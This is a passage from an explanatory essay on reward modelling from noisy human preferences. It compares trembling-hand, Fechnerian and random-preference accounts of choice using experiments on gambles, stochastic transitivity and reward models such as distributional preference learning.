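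The symmetry condition fails for the users who disagree about jokes. Their average is −0.2, so the departures from it are +1.2 for 70 per cent of users and −2.8 for the rest. Most choices favour the joke, so the sign estimator does too, despite the negative average.

The method also has practical drawbacks. It recovers the order of the responses, or the direction of the average vector, but not the size of the gaps between responses. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for most estimators. The loss is a step function, so training has to use a smooth approximation that becomes steeper over time.

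Halpern and colleagues report that many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise. If they then fit Bradley-Terry scores to those choices, the scores rank responses by how many others each one beats. Response A would then come first among the three in the table, as it does when ranked by average utility.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer either response in 43,834 pairs from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers fitted a vector of 2,880 feature weights to each simulated person and treated the average of the 200 vectors as the truth. They then generated choices from these people and fitted a vector to those choices with each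 method. The fitted vector was 63 degrees from the true average with the ordinary loss and 41 degrees with the sign estimator, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. The ordinary fit disagreed with the true average about which response was better in 12 per cent of pairs, and the sign estimator in 8 per cent. When the researchers multiplied the variance of people's tastes by twelve, these disagreement rates rose to 18 and 11 per cent.

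The simulation did not force tastes to be symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from its assumption. But the simulated people were rather alike. For a typical pair of responses, two people differed by only about ten percentage points in how likely they were to prefer a given one. The simulation also built in logistic errors, so it does not show what would happen if each choice perfectly followed a momentary preference.

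### One person in several moods

All these results also apply to a single user whose tastes vary. Suppose someone enjoys a joke on 70 per cent of evenings and finds it hurtful on the other 30 per cent, when the problem they are asking about makes them anxious. With the same utilities as before, jokes do this user more harm than good on average, but a reward model trained on the user's choices still favours jokes.

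Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the reward model more information. An anxious user's prompt may show the anxiety, and a reward model can learn to score jokes differently for such prompts. The mood is then no longer hidden context, and the model only has to combine the variation that does not show in the prompt into one score.

Combining moods differs from combining people in two ways. First, people can vote strategically against each other, which doesn't happen between one person's moods. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. An annotator who wants A to win and thinks B is its main rival can help A by choosing C over B, even if they prefer B.

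Second, an average requires a common unit. Multiplying someone's utilities by ten on anxious evenings changes none of their choices on those evenings, but it changes their average. The same problem arises between people, because nobody can directly observe whether one person's loss of 3 is really three times another's gain of 1. A single user may be able to compare their own moods by considering a package deal, such as whether they would accept a joke in every answer, knowing how their moods vary. *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty* (Karni and Safra, 2015) models such people, whose choices depend on randomly selected states of mind and who have their own perception of how those states come about. But the user must also be in some mood when considering the deal, and people in a good mood may underestimate how much a joke will hurt in a bad one.

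### Which choices count as mistakes

The account suggests averaging over occasions. If every choice was right for the mood in which the person made it, no mood should count more than the others, and a policy that cannot detect the mood does the most good by maximising average utility. The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument in 1955 for the case of many people rather than many moods, and Aouad and colleagues use it to justify their target. If individuals and society both follow the axioms of expected utility, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be the sum of individual utilities, up to a choice of unit and zero point.

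Shirali and colleagues offer a different argument for averages. Choices determine each type's rewards only up to a constant, so a rule for combining rewards should give the same order whatever constants the developer uses. Suppose response 1 is worth 3 to type A and 1 to type B, and response 2 is worth 0 to type A and 2 to type B. A rule that looks only at the worse-off type picks response 1, because 1 is more than 0. Adding 10 to all of type A's rewards changes none of their choices, but now the rule picks response 2. The average favours response 1 either way. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums plus a constant meet this requirement. However, they assume that every type makes errors of the same size, which provides a common unit for comparing rewards across types. If people simply follow their current preference, there are no errors to provide the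 unit that the argument needs.

Others would give more weight to considered judgement. Harsanyi later distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from the true preferences they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. An annotator might choose the concise mortgage answer because they missed an exception that applies to them. They would presumably change their mind if someone pointed it out, so the choice was a mistake. If they chose it because they had only five minutes to read, they would probably stand by it. A developer could separate these cases by showing annotators their conflicting choices and asking which they want to keep.

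The main objection is that reflection is itself a mood. A relaxed, unhurried annotator will tend to favour thorough answers, and a policy trained on such judgements would serve a hurried reader badly. We also cannot tell from the choices alone which mood is right, since the same random term can represent a misjudgement or a mood. Anyone who treats the considered preference as fixed and the rest as error is adopting the Fechnerian account because of a view about what is good for people, rather than evidence about how they choose.

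Some variation may be deliberate rather than a mistake or a change of mind. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences* distinguishes people who fail to choose their best option from people who vary their answers on purpose, to hedge or to limit regret. Correcting the second group's less common answers would remove choices they meant to make. But the experiments with coin tosses suggest that deliberate variation is probably a small part of the total.

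A third position is that conflicting choices do not need to be resolved. In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed counting A as better for a person than B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. They excluded choices that clearly rest on a misunderstanding. Under this rule, an annotator who picks the thorough answer 70 per cent of the time has no ranking of the two answers. The rule avoids favouring the choices made in one mood over those made in another, but a developer who followed it strictly would have little left to train on, because for most pairs that are at all close, annotators sometimes reverse their choice.

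Averaging seems the best default for variation that annotators would stand by, and considered judgement should be used only for choices they would take back. Ordinary comparisons are not enough to determine either one, because pairwise choices by anonymous annotators do not in general reveal average utility, and the training record does not show whether an annotator would repeat a choice.

### Scores with a spread

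Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeping more of the variation. In *distributional preference learning*, the reward model gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of one number. One version uses a normal distribution, for which the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The predicted choice probability is

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

which is Thurstone's general model with a separate spread for each response. Another version divides the utility scale into ten levels and outputs a probability for each. The spread describes variation in the annotators' choices and not a shortage of data, so it need not disappear as the dataset grows.

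The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The type of prompt usually revealed the criterion, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other criterion. The reward model then had no way to infer which criterion had produced a label. The normal version of the method detected that this information was missing. The features of the responses explained 53 per cent of the variation in utility in the combined data, compared with 89 per cent with helpfulness labels alone and 77 per cent with harmlessness labels alone.

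They also compared scores for 187 pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training. A developer can rank responses by the mean of each response's score distribution or, more cautiously, by its first percentile.

| Reward model | Harmful response scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
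| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when responses were ranked by their mean scores. The improvement came entirely from the cautious rule, which penalises a response that scores well on one criterion and badly on the other. That rule worked here because the researchers already knew that the harmful response was the wrong one.

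Choices may vary because annotators disagree with one another, because each of them changes their mind, or because the response is hard to judge, and a wide distribution does not show which of these is the cause. The cautious rule would therefore also penalise correct advice about dividing a pension, only because annotators often misjudge it.

The method also describes each response separately. Suppose responses A and C please the same half of users and B pleases the other half. All three have the same distribution of utilities, so the method cannot distinguish giving everyone A and then B, which pleases each user once, from giving everyone A and then C, which pleases half of users twice and the rest never. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, though they consider it unimportant when a model produces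 only one response. They propose learning a set of complete reward functions instead. They start with many random candidates, go through the comparisons in random order, and at each one drop the candidates that contradict the annotator, unless that would leave none. The survivors of many such rounds, with small random changes, form the next set of candidates. Each function in the final set should suit some group of annotators, but somebody still has to decide which function to use for a user whose group is unknown.

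If we model reward as a distribution across users, we must still choose a statistic to score responses by. A joke that 98 per cent of users love and 2 per cent mildly dislike is clearly worth including if we use the mean, but it is worse than no joke if we use the first percentile.

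## Repeated questions and clearly worse options

Two experimental designs help separate misjudgements, slips and changes of preference. In one, people answer the same questions again. In the other, they can pick an option that is worse than another, whatever their mood or taste.

### Asking again

If a person chooses A over B with probability p, and each answer is an independent draw, two answers to the same question differ with probability

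p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The three accounts explain p differently, but the reversal rate depends only on p. A 70/30 split between the mortgage answers gives a reversal rate of 42 per cent under all three. Repeating a single pair therefore shows that the annotator is inconsistent, but not why.

We can learn more by comparing reversal rates across many pairs. On the trembling-hand account, a tremble rate of w gives an error rate of w/2 in every pair, so the reversal rate is the same whether the options are nearly equal or far apart. At w = 0.2, it is 18 per cent. On the Fechnerian account, with logistic errors of scale 1, the reversal rate falls from almost 50 per cent for a tiny utility gap to 21 per cent for a gap of 2 and 4 per cent for a gap of 4. Random preferences allow any rate from zero to 50 per cent, depending on how often a person's mood favours each option.

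Real reversal rates vary widely between questions. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between gambles in ten pairs, three times each, with other questions in between. In three of the pairs, one gamble was clearly more attractive, though not better in every respect, and at most 3 per cent of students varied their answers to any one of these pairs. In four pairs without an obvious winner, 39 to 51 per cent of students varied their answers, which implies reversal rates of 26 to 34 per cent.

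Alós-Ferrer and colleagues covered the middle of the range with 30 new pairs. They estimated each student's utility function from 20 separate questions and used it to predict the utility gap in the repeated pairs. Students were less consistent when the two predicted utilities were closer. Fitting the utilities to the inconsistencies could not have produced this relationship, because the utilities came from different questions.

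These results rule out a constant tremble as the whole explanation. The Fechnerian account predicts them, but random preferences can produce them too. If a person's preferences differ only slightly from one mood to the next, the person will consistently choose an option that is much better than the other, but will sometimes switch when the two are close.

### Options that nobody should want

A *dominated option*, one that is worse than the other under every preference considered possible, separates these two accounts. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues give an example with two gambles, G and H. Each offers an even chance of €20, and otherwise G pays 5 cents and H pays nothing.

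On the random-preference account, everybody chooses G every time, because people prefer more money to less in every mood. On the Fechnerian account, a small error in judging the difference between the gambles is enough to reverse the choice, because their expected values differ by only 2.5 cents. If the error has a standard deviation of €1, people pick H 49 per cent of the time. On the trembling-hand account, people pick H by slipping, and they do so as often as they would if the consolation prize were €5.

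The next table combines the two designs and shows the predicted reversal rates. The tremble predictions use w = 0.2, and the Fechnerian predictions use logistic errors of scale 1.

| Pair | Trembling hand | Fechnerian | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither option dominated, utility gap 0.25 | 18% | 49% | 0 to 50% |
| Neither option dominated, utility gap 4 | 18% | 4% | 0 to 50% |
| One option dominated, utility gap 0.25 | 18% | 49% | 0% |
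| One option dominated, utility gap 4 | 18% | 4% | 0% |

The most revealing pairs are those in the third row, where one option is dominated but only slightly worse.

For AI responses, an experimenter could pair the thorough mortgage answer with a copy that gets one interest rate wrong. No reader in any mood would want the copy. However, an annotator may not notice the wrong figure, whereas a person comparing G and H has all the relevant numbers on the screen. Annotators who chose the copy might have slipped or misjudged it. The experimenter would need copies with errors of different sizes to tell which. Slips would be equally common for all the copies, while misjudgements would become rarer as the errors became more obvious.

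### Ninety-two students and 45 pairs

*Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (Loomes and Sugden, 1998) combined both designs in one experiment. Two groups of 46 students each faced 45 pairs of gambles twice. In 40 of the pairs, neither gamble dominated the other. In the other five, one gamble did, usually because its chance of the best prize was 0.05 higher and its chance of the worst prize was 0.05 lower.

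On the 40 ordinary pairs, the students reversed 18.4 per cent of their answers. On the five dominance pairs, they picked the dominated gamble in 13 of 920 choices, or 1.4 per cent.

One tremble rate cannot explain both numbers. If a slip leads to the worse gamble with probability e, which is w/2, the reversal rate is 2e(1 − e). Setting this equal to 0.184 and solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.184)) / 2 = 0.102.

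Students who slipped that often would have picked the dominated gamble about 94 times instead of 13. A slip rate estimated from those 13 choices would be too low to explain how often students changed their answers to repeated questions.

| | Reversals in 3,680 ordinary pairs | Dominated gambles in 920 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 676 | 13 |
| Tremble rate w = 0.205, chosen to match the reversals | 676 | 94 |
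| Tremble rate w = 0.028, chosen to match the violations | 103 | 13 |

The Fechnerian account, which treats mistakes as errors in utility, also has difficulty explaining these error rates. As a rough calculation, if all the ordinary pairs have the same utility gap, their error rate of 10.2 per cent implies a gap of 2.2 in Bradley-Terry terms. The dominance pairs' error rate of 1.4 per cent implies a gap of 4.2, about twice as large. But as Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues point out, the differences in expected value were mostly smaller in the dominance pairs, so on the Fechnerian account dominance violations should have been at least as common as errors in the ordinary pairs.

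The random preference model comes closest, predicting no violations, but it cannot account for the 13 that occurred. Loomes and Sugden concluded that each of the three models failed in its own way. Varying preferences combined with a few mistakes would fit both results.

Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden followed this up in 2002 by fitting combined models to all the students' choices. They allowed people to differ from one another and tried various combinations of the accounts of chance with two theories of choice, expected utility and rank-dependent theory. In rank-dependent theory, people also distort the probabilities, in a way that depends on whether an outcome is among the better or the worse ones. The best model, random preferences with trembles, used rank-dependent theory. As the students gained experience, slips became rarer and their choices moved closer to expected utility.

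### How much rests on five pairs

The argument from dominance rests on only five pairs of gambles, and a defender of the Fechnerian account can explain those with one extra assumption. People may first check whether one gamble is at least as good as the other in every respect and, if it is, take it without estimating what either is worth. Errors in utility would then affect only the remaining choices. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 prospect theory includes such a check, in an editing stage that removes obviously dominated options. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues accept that this assumption would be enough to defend the account if dominance were its only problem.

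Students in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment recognised dominance well even when almost nothing was at stake. In one pair, one gamble paid 17 or 18 tokens with equal chances and the other paid 17 for certain. The expected difference was half a token, or 2.5 cents, yet only 6 per cent of students varied their answers. In an ordinary pair with an expected difference of 7.25 tokens, 39 per cent did. A Fechnerian model with one noise scale for all pairs cannot easily explain this, but varying preferences and an editing stage both can, because the student only has to see that 18 is more than 17.

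An experimenter could separate these two explanations by disguising the dominance, for example by describing the gambles in ways that make them hard to compare. If inconsistent choices come from errors in utility, people should then sometimes choose the dominated gamble, but if they come from preferences that vary without error, people would still never choose it.

The low violation rate may also depend on who takes part and how. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment and found that 24 per cent of participants varied their answers to at least one dominance question. This is weaker evidence against the random-preference prediction than it sounds, because it counts people rather than answers. With three such questions asked three times each, an error rate of 3 per cent per answer would lead 24 per cent of people to make at least one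 error. In the original experiment, where 6 per cent varied, the corresponding error rate is 0.7 per cent. If every wrong answer was a slip, the tremble rate w is about 6 per cent in the repeated experiment and 1.4 per cent in the original. Together with the 2.8 per cent from the 13 violations, this suggests that paid laboratory participants answer at random a few per cent of the time.

Unlike other tests of these models, dominance tests need no particular theory of preferences, because almost every theory implies that people want the better of two such gambles. Loomes and Sugden also tested a condition that assumes each person has fixed expected utilities and makes errors of constant size. Suppose A and B are each replaced, with the same probability, by a third gamble. Swapping this third gamble for another should not change how often people choose the option containing A, because the common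 part cancels out of the difference in utility. The students' choices clearly violated this condition.

Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, points out that this could mean the errors are not Fechnerian, people do not maximise expected utility, or both. Ryan splits the condition into weaker parts that test these assumptions separately. One part requires that people choose A over a gamble with a 0.9 chance of A and a 0.1 chance of B exactly as often as they choose a gamble with a 0.1 chance of A and a 0.9 chance of B over B itself. In both cases the chance of getting A differs by 10 percentage points between the two options, so the difference in expected utility is the same. If people pass this test but fail Loomes and Sugden's, they do not maximise expected utility, but their errors may still be Fechnerian.

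### Other comparisons of the accounts

Studies from the same period disagree about which account fits best, though few support a constant error rate. Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, tested six restrictions on choice probabilities. They used an effect in which people become more willing to gamble when the experimenter reduces the chances of winning in both options by the same factor. The data supported only two of the restrictions, one about groups and one about individuals. The assumptions about how people differ, which researchers need to draw strong conclusions from group data, all failed. The versions of the individual model that were specific enough to estimate also failed.

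*Investigation to Stochastic Preference Theory Using Experimental Data* (Carbone, 1998) compared all three accounts and found that a constant error rate did not fit particularly well. Normally distributed errors and random preferences both fitted considerably better, and Carbone suggested ways to test between them. But a year later, Carbone and Hey found that a constant error rate generally fitted better than normally distributed errors when they combined each with a suitable theory of choice. The type of error that fitted best also differed between people much more clearly than chance would produce.

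Part of this disagreement may come from comparing models in their pure forms. A pure Fechnerian model makes a mistake almost impossible when one option is much better, so a single such mistake greatly worsens its fit. In a constant-error model, that mistake is as likely as any other. The constant-error model could therefore seem to fit better for someone who misjudges close pairs and also slips once or twice on easy ones. Adding a small tremble to the Fechnerian model, as Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden recommended, removes this disadvantage.

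Later experiments looked for differences between the accounts that did not involve dominance. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues asked people to value the same gambles six times in each of two ways. In one task, people stated what sure sum they considered as good as the gamble. In the other, they stated what chance of winning €120 they considered as good as the gamble.

Two of their gambles show why this distinguishes the accounts. R (risky) offers a 25 per cent chance of €84, and S (safe) offers an 80 per cent chance of €22. The table gives the answers of an imaginary person whose utility for m euros is m in a bold mood and √m in a cautious one.

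| | Bold mood | Cautious mood |
|---|---|---|
| Sure sum as good as R | €21.00 | €5.25 |
| Sure sum as good as S | €17.60 | €14.08 |
| Chance of €120 as good as R | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| Chance of €120 as good as S | 14.7% | 34.3% |

This person's valuations of R vary more in money, and those of S vary more in chances, because a change of mood matters most when people compare things that differ a lot in risk. R is very different in risk from a sure sum but quite similar to a small chance of €120, while S is quite similar to a sure sum but very different from a small chance of €120.

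If the variation came from errors attached to each gamble, the gamble with larger errors should have produced more variable answers in both tasks. The researchers concluded that the results cast serious doubt on Fechnerian models of this kind and that random preferences looked more suitable.

*Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk* (Butler, Isoni and Loomes, 2012) found the same pattern in ordinary choices, which don't require people to give a number. Its 138 participants compared a long shot, a 25 per cent chance of £40, and a safer bet, a 90 or 65 per cent chance of £10, with the same set of alternatives. Some alternatives were sure sums from £4 to £10, and others were chances of 10 to 25 per cent of winning £60. Each participant faced every choice at least three times.

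In a Fechnerian model, the more gradually people abandon a bet as the alternative improves, the larger the errors attributed to that bet. The long shot seemed to have larger errors than the safer bet when the alternatives were sure sums, but smaller errors when they were the riskier chances of £60. If the errors belonged to the bets themselves, the same bet would have the larger errors in both sets of comparisons.

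Butler and colleagues leave open the possibility that people sometimes misjudge value. Their calculations show that random preferences can produce the pattern, but so can a newer Fechnerian model in which the size of the error depends on both options in the pair. Another model of that type, proposed by Wilcox, could not. The pattern is inconsistent with the assumption that each option has its own independent error, whatever it is compared with. Reward models that estimate a separate spread for each response make the same assumption. It would be wrong if, for instance, people judged a long, cautious answer inconsistently against short, confident answers but consistently against other long, cautious answers, as they might.

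### Switching on purpose

All three accounts treat every answer as a new draw, independent of earlier answers. Agranov and Ortoleva's main experiment tested a case where this is hard to believe. After the spaced questions, the same 80 students answered seven of them again, each three times in a row, and knew about the repetition in advance.

Moods seldom change within seconds, and a person who has just worked out which gamble is better has little reason to work it out again. If so, explanations based on misjudgement and on random preferences both predict that people will give the same answer all three times. But 71 per cent of the students varied their answers to at least one question, compared with 90 per cent when the repeats were far apart. Almost all of this variation was on the four questions without an obvious winner, and no student varied their answer to the one dominance question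 in this part. A constant tremble would have affected all the questions equally.

Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most students varied their answers deliberately. Of the 80 students, 61 per cent switched in both parts but never on a dominance question. Another 23 per cent switched only when the repeats were far apart, as would be expected if switching came from misjudgements or random preferences, and 6 per cent never switched. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79 per cent of those who had switched in the second part said they did so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

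Switching between A and B is a way to hedge even when the experimenter pays for only one randomly selected round, because it gives the person a mixture of the two. Someone who picks A twice and B once when asked the same question three times will play A with probability two thirds if that question is selected.

Under expected utility, a mixture like this is worth the weighted average of its two parts, so it is never better than the better part. Wanting the mixture therefore requires a different kind of preference. In the model that Agranov and Ortoleva use, people have several utility functions and value a gamble by the one that gives the lowest certainty equivalent. An annotator with a similar rule might rate the thorough mortgage answer 8 for completeness and 2 for saving time, and the concise one 2 and 8. If the lower rating decides, each answer is worth 2. An even mixture averages 5 on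 both, so this annotator would rather alternate than always choose the same answer. Completeness and saving time resemble the moods in the random-preference account, but here the annotator weighs them both at once.

This model fits two other results. Students whose choices violated expected utility on separate questions also tended to switch more. In addition, 29 per cent paid one token, or 5 cents, at least once to let a simulated coin decide between the gambles. People whose tastes vary but who always follow expected utility would never pay for this, because taking the gamble they prefer at that moment is always at least as good as flipping the coin and costs nothing.

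In short follow-up experiments, participants answered a single question three times in a row. Half switched when choosing between gambles with ten times the original stakes, 34 per cent when choosing between payments at different dates, and 42 per cent when choosing how to divide money among participants. The switching, which may have been deliberate, was therefore not limited to small stakes or to gambles.

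The conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing random happens between repeats. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data do not rule out a model in which utility receives a new shock each time, even when the person knows the question is the same. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that such a model is quite plausible, because many psychologists think people judge value by sampling from memory, and a new sample can give a different answer seconds later. They add that announcing the repeats may have suggested to students that the experimenters expected some variety in their answers.

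Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also dispute an argument about the spaced questions. Agranov and Ortoleva found that differences in utility explained little once they controlled for whether a question was hard or easy, which would count against the Fechnerian account. But the expected values differed by 15 to 60 tokens in the easy questions and by at most 7.25 in the hard ones, so controlling for difficulty already captured most of the information about utility. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues restricted their own data to the same seven pairs, the effect of utility disappeared too, although it was clear across all 37 pairs.

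The dispute is not entirely settled. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the original experiment and report that task difficulty does not explain why people switch. The paper links switching to conflicts between features that stand out, such as the probabilities of the best and worst outcomes.

Adamo and Coricelli looked for evidence in people's mouse movements. They showed the two gambles at opposite edges of the screen and measured the area between the cursor's path and a straight line to the chosen gamble. A strongly curved path suggests that the other gamble attracted the person along the way. Switching was nearly as common as in the original experiment, with 84 per cent of participants switching on spaced repeats and 65 per cent on immediate ones.

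In the immediate repeats, the paths became much straighter after the first answer. People may have decided on all three answers at the start and then carried out that plan, but they also have less to read and compare when they have just seen the question, which would also make the later paths straighter. In the spaced repeats, the curvature stayed the same throughout. Adamo and Coricelli interpret this as a sign that people use later choices to balance earlier ones. However, someone who did not recognise the question and judged it afresh each time would, on average, also produce equally curved paths.

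Balancing would show more directly in the answers themselves. If a person's choice probability stays the same, independent draws produce a reversal between two answers at most 50 per cent of the time, whereas someone aiming for an even split reverses every time. With three answers, independent draws produce some variation at most 75 per cent of the time. In Agranov and Ortoleva's data, the highest share with varied answers on any question was 51 per cent for spaced repeats and 48 per cent for immediate ones. This is no more switching than the three standard accounts allow, so the case for deliberate variation has to rest on its timing, the purchased coin tosses and students' written reasons.

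Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that people sometimes want to randomise when an experimenter makes the option obvious, as happens when repeats are announced and immediate. They object to explaining ordinary inconsistency in the same way, because the mixtures students chose openly did not match the proportions in their spaced answers. Anyone using repeated questions to compare misjudgements, slips and changing preferences should therefore space the repeats out and not announce them. Otherwise some people will vary their answers because they want to randomise, which none of the three accounts describes.

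## Chains of comparisons, similar options and larger menus

Each test so far uses one pair of options. Questions about three options give further ways to tell the accounts apart, because each account limits how the answers about different pairs can be related.

### From two comparisons to a third

Write p(A, B) for the probability of choosing A over B, and suppose that p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least one half. Three conditions, each stricter than the one before, limit how low p(A, C) can be:

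- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: p(A, C) is at least one half.
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity*: p(A, C) is at least the smaller of p(A, B) and p(B, C).
- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: p(A, C) is at least the larger of p(A, B) and p(B, C).

If people choose A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity require them to choose A over C at least 50, 60 and 80 per cent of the time, respectively.

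Suppose A beats B 70 per cent of the time, and B beats C 70 per cent of the time. The accounts differ in how often they predict A will beat C.

| Account | How often A beats C |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 84.5% |
| Fechnerian, normal errors | 85.3% |
| Fechnerian, any single error distribution | 70 to 100% |
| Constant tremble | 70% |
| Random preference | 40 to 100% |

In the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds add up, so two gaps of 0.85 make a gap of 1.69. Under any Fechnerian model, A must have a higher utility than B, and B a higher utility than C. The difference between A and C is then larger than either of the other two, and a larger difference cannot make people choose the better option less often. A is therefore chosen over C at least 70 per cent of the time. The share can be exactly 70 per cent only if the link function is flat over that range, which Ryan's definition of a Fechnerian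 model allows. A trembling-hand annotator who ranks the options A, B, C makes a mistake 30 per cent of the time in every pair, including A against C.

On the random-preference account, the answer depends on which rankings lie behind the two 70 per cent shares. These two distributions reach the limits.

| Ranking, best first | Lowest share for A over C | Highest share for A over C |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | 40% |
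| A, C, B | 0% | 30% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 30% |
| B, C, A | 30% | 0% |
| C, A, B | 30% | 0% |
| C, B, A | 0% | 0% |
| **A above C** | **40%** | **100%** |

The share of rankings that place A above C cannot fall below 40 per cent. Only 30 per cent place B above A, and only 30 per cent place C above B, so at least 40 per cent do neither and must run A, B, C. Mixtures of the two distributions produce every share between theirs, including Bradley-Terry's 84.5 per cent.

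The distribution with the lowest share produces a majority cycle. A beats B 70 per cent of the time, B beats C 70 per cent of the time, and C beats A 60 per cent of the time. Even weak transitivity fails, although each ranking is consistent. If the rankings belong to different annotators instead of different moods, this is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. A Bradley-Terry fit to the cycle, with all pairs equally common, puts A 0.13 above B and B 0.13 above C. It therefore scores A above C, although C was chosen over A more often.

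A share clearly above or below 70 per cent would rule out constant trembles alone, and a share clearly below it would also rule out every Fechnerian model with a single error distribution. Only a share below 40 per cent would rule out the random-preference account.

An experiment can only estimate these probabilities. Most statistical tests assume transitivity unless the data clearly contradict it, so a small experiment will usually fail to find a violation. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumes intransitivity and tests whether the data rule it out. Suppose people choose A over B and B over C 70 per cent of the time, and A over C 80 per cent of the time. Transitivity could still fail if the true split between A and C were even, or if both of the other splits were. Toyoda's statistic measures how much worse the better of these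 two explanations fits the data than the observed shares do. It must exceed about 4.2 to rule out intransitivity with a 5 per cent risk of error. With 10 answers per pair it is 3.3, which is too low, and with 20 it is 6.6, which is enough. Reward-modelling datasets seldom repeat a pair, so a developer would need to collect new data to run this test.

### When two options are nearly the same

Strong transitivity can fail when some pairs are much easier to compare than others, as the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen pointed out in 1958. In a well-known version, usually attributed to the statistician Leonard Savage, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child immediately chooses it over the plain bicycle but still cannot decide between it and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child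 to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time.

The same thing could happen with the mortgage answers. Suppose annotators choose the thorough answer over the concise one 70 per cent of the time. They also compare the thorough answer with a copy that corrects one typing error, and choose the copy 99 per cent of the time. They barely care about the error, but the two texts are otherwise identical. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply to 99 × 7/3 = 231, so the corrected answer should beat the concise one 99.6 per cent of the time. Real annotators would presumably choose it only slightly more than 70 per cent of the time.

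Correlated errors can explain this. An annotator who overrates the thorough answer, perhaps because it sounds authoritative, will overrate the corrected copy by almost the same amount, so the two errors nearly cancel in a comparison. Suppose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors on the two thorough versions have a correlation of 0.999. The difference between those errors has a standard deviation of 0.045, so a utility difference of 0.10 is enough for annotators to choose the corrected version over the original 99 per cent of the time. If errors on the concise answer are independent of the others, annotators choose the corrected version over the concise one 72.5 per cent of the time.

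A reward model fitted to all three pairs, each equally common, gets the relative importance of the two differences badly wrong.

| Comparison | True difference in utility | Fitted Bradley-Terry gap |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected over original thorough answer | 0.10 | 1.69 |
| Original thorough answer over concise answer | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Correcting the typing error is worth about a seventh as much as choosing the thorough answer over the concise one, but the fitted reward makes it worth almost eight times as much. Giving each prompt its own noise scale would not help, because all three comparisons share a prompt.

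Varying tastes explain the pattern equally well. If annotators prefer the corrected version to the original in every mood, it wins 100 per cent of the time. If no mood places the concise answer between the two, each version beats the concise answer 70 per cent of the time. The similarity test can therefore rule out independent errors of constant size, but it cannot distinguish correlated errors from varying tastes.

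### Dividing by the distance between options

He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, study a model that keeps a fixed utility for each option but lets some pairs be easier to compare than others. The psychologist Henry Halff proposed it in 1976:

P(A chosen over B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B)).

F is a strictly increasing link function. The distance d(A, B) measures how different the options are. It must be the same in both directions, be zero only between an option and itself, and never be longer from A to C directly than through B. A small difference in utility can then produce a lopsided split if the options are close together. The model with correlated normal errors is a special case, in which the distance is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. If all distances are equal, the model is an ordinary Fechnerian model.

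He and Natenzon prove that choice probabilities over a finite set of options fit this formula if and only if they satisfy moderate transitivity. Their version of the condition is slightly stricter than the usual one because p(A, C) must exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities unless all three are equal.

It is easy to see why the formula implies at least the usual version. Let k be the smaller of the two ratios for A against B and B against C, and suppose k is not negative. Then

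u(A) − u(C) ≥ k · d(A, B) + k · d(B, C) ≥ k · d(A, C).

The first step adds the two utility differences, and the second uses the rule about distances. The ratio for A against C is therefore at least k, and A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is less frequent.

The 70/70 example cannot distinguish this model from an ordinary Fechnerian one, because that requires a chain whose two probabilities differ. He and Natenzon collect several such chains from earlier experiments. Amos Tversky and Edward Russo showed pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and asked which had the larger area. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer recorded thousands of choices between gambles by 21 male students at Caltech, and adjusted a risky and a safe gamble until each student was roughly indifferent between them. Lea and Ryan recorded hundreds of choices by female túngara frogs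 between the calls of three males.

| Chain from A to B to C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly larger rectangle, smaller one of similar shape, smaller one of different shape | 85% | 50% | 67% |
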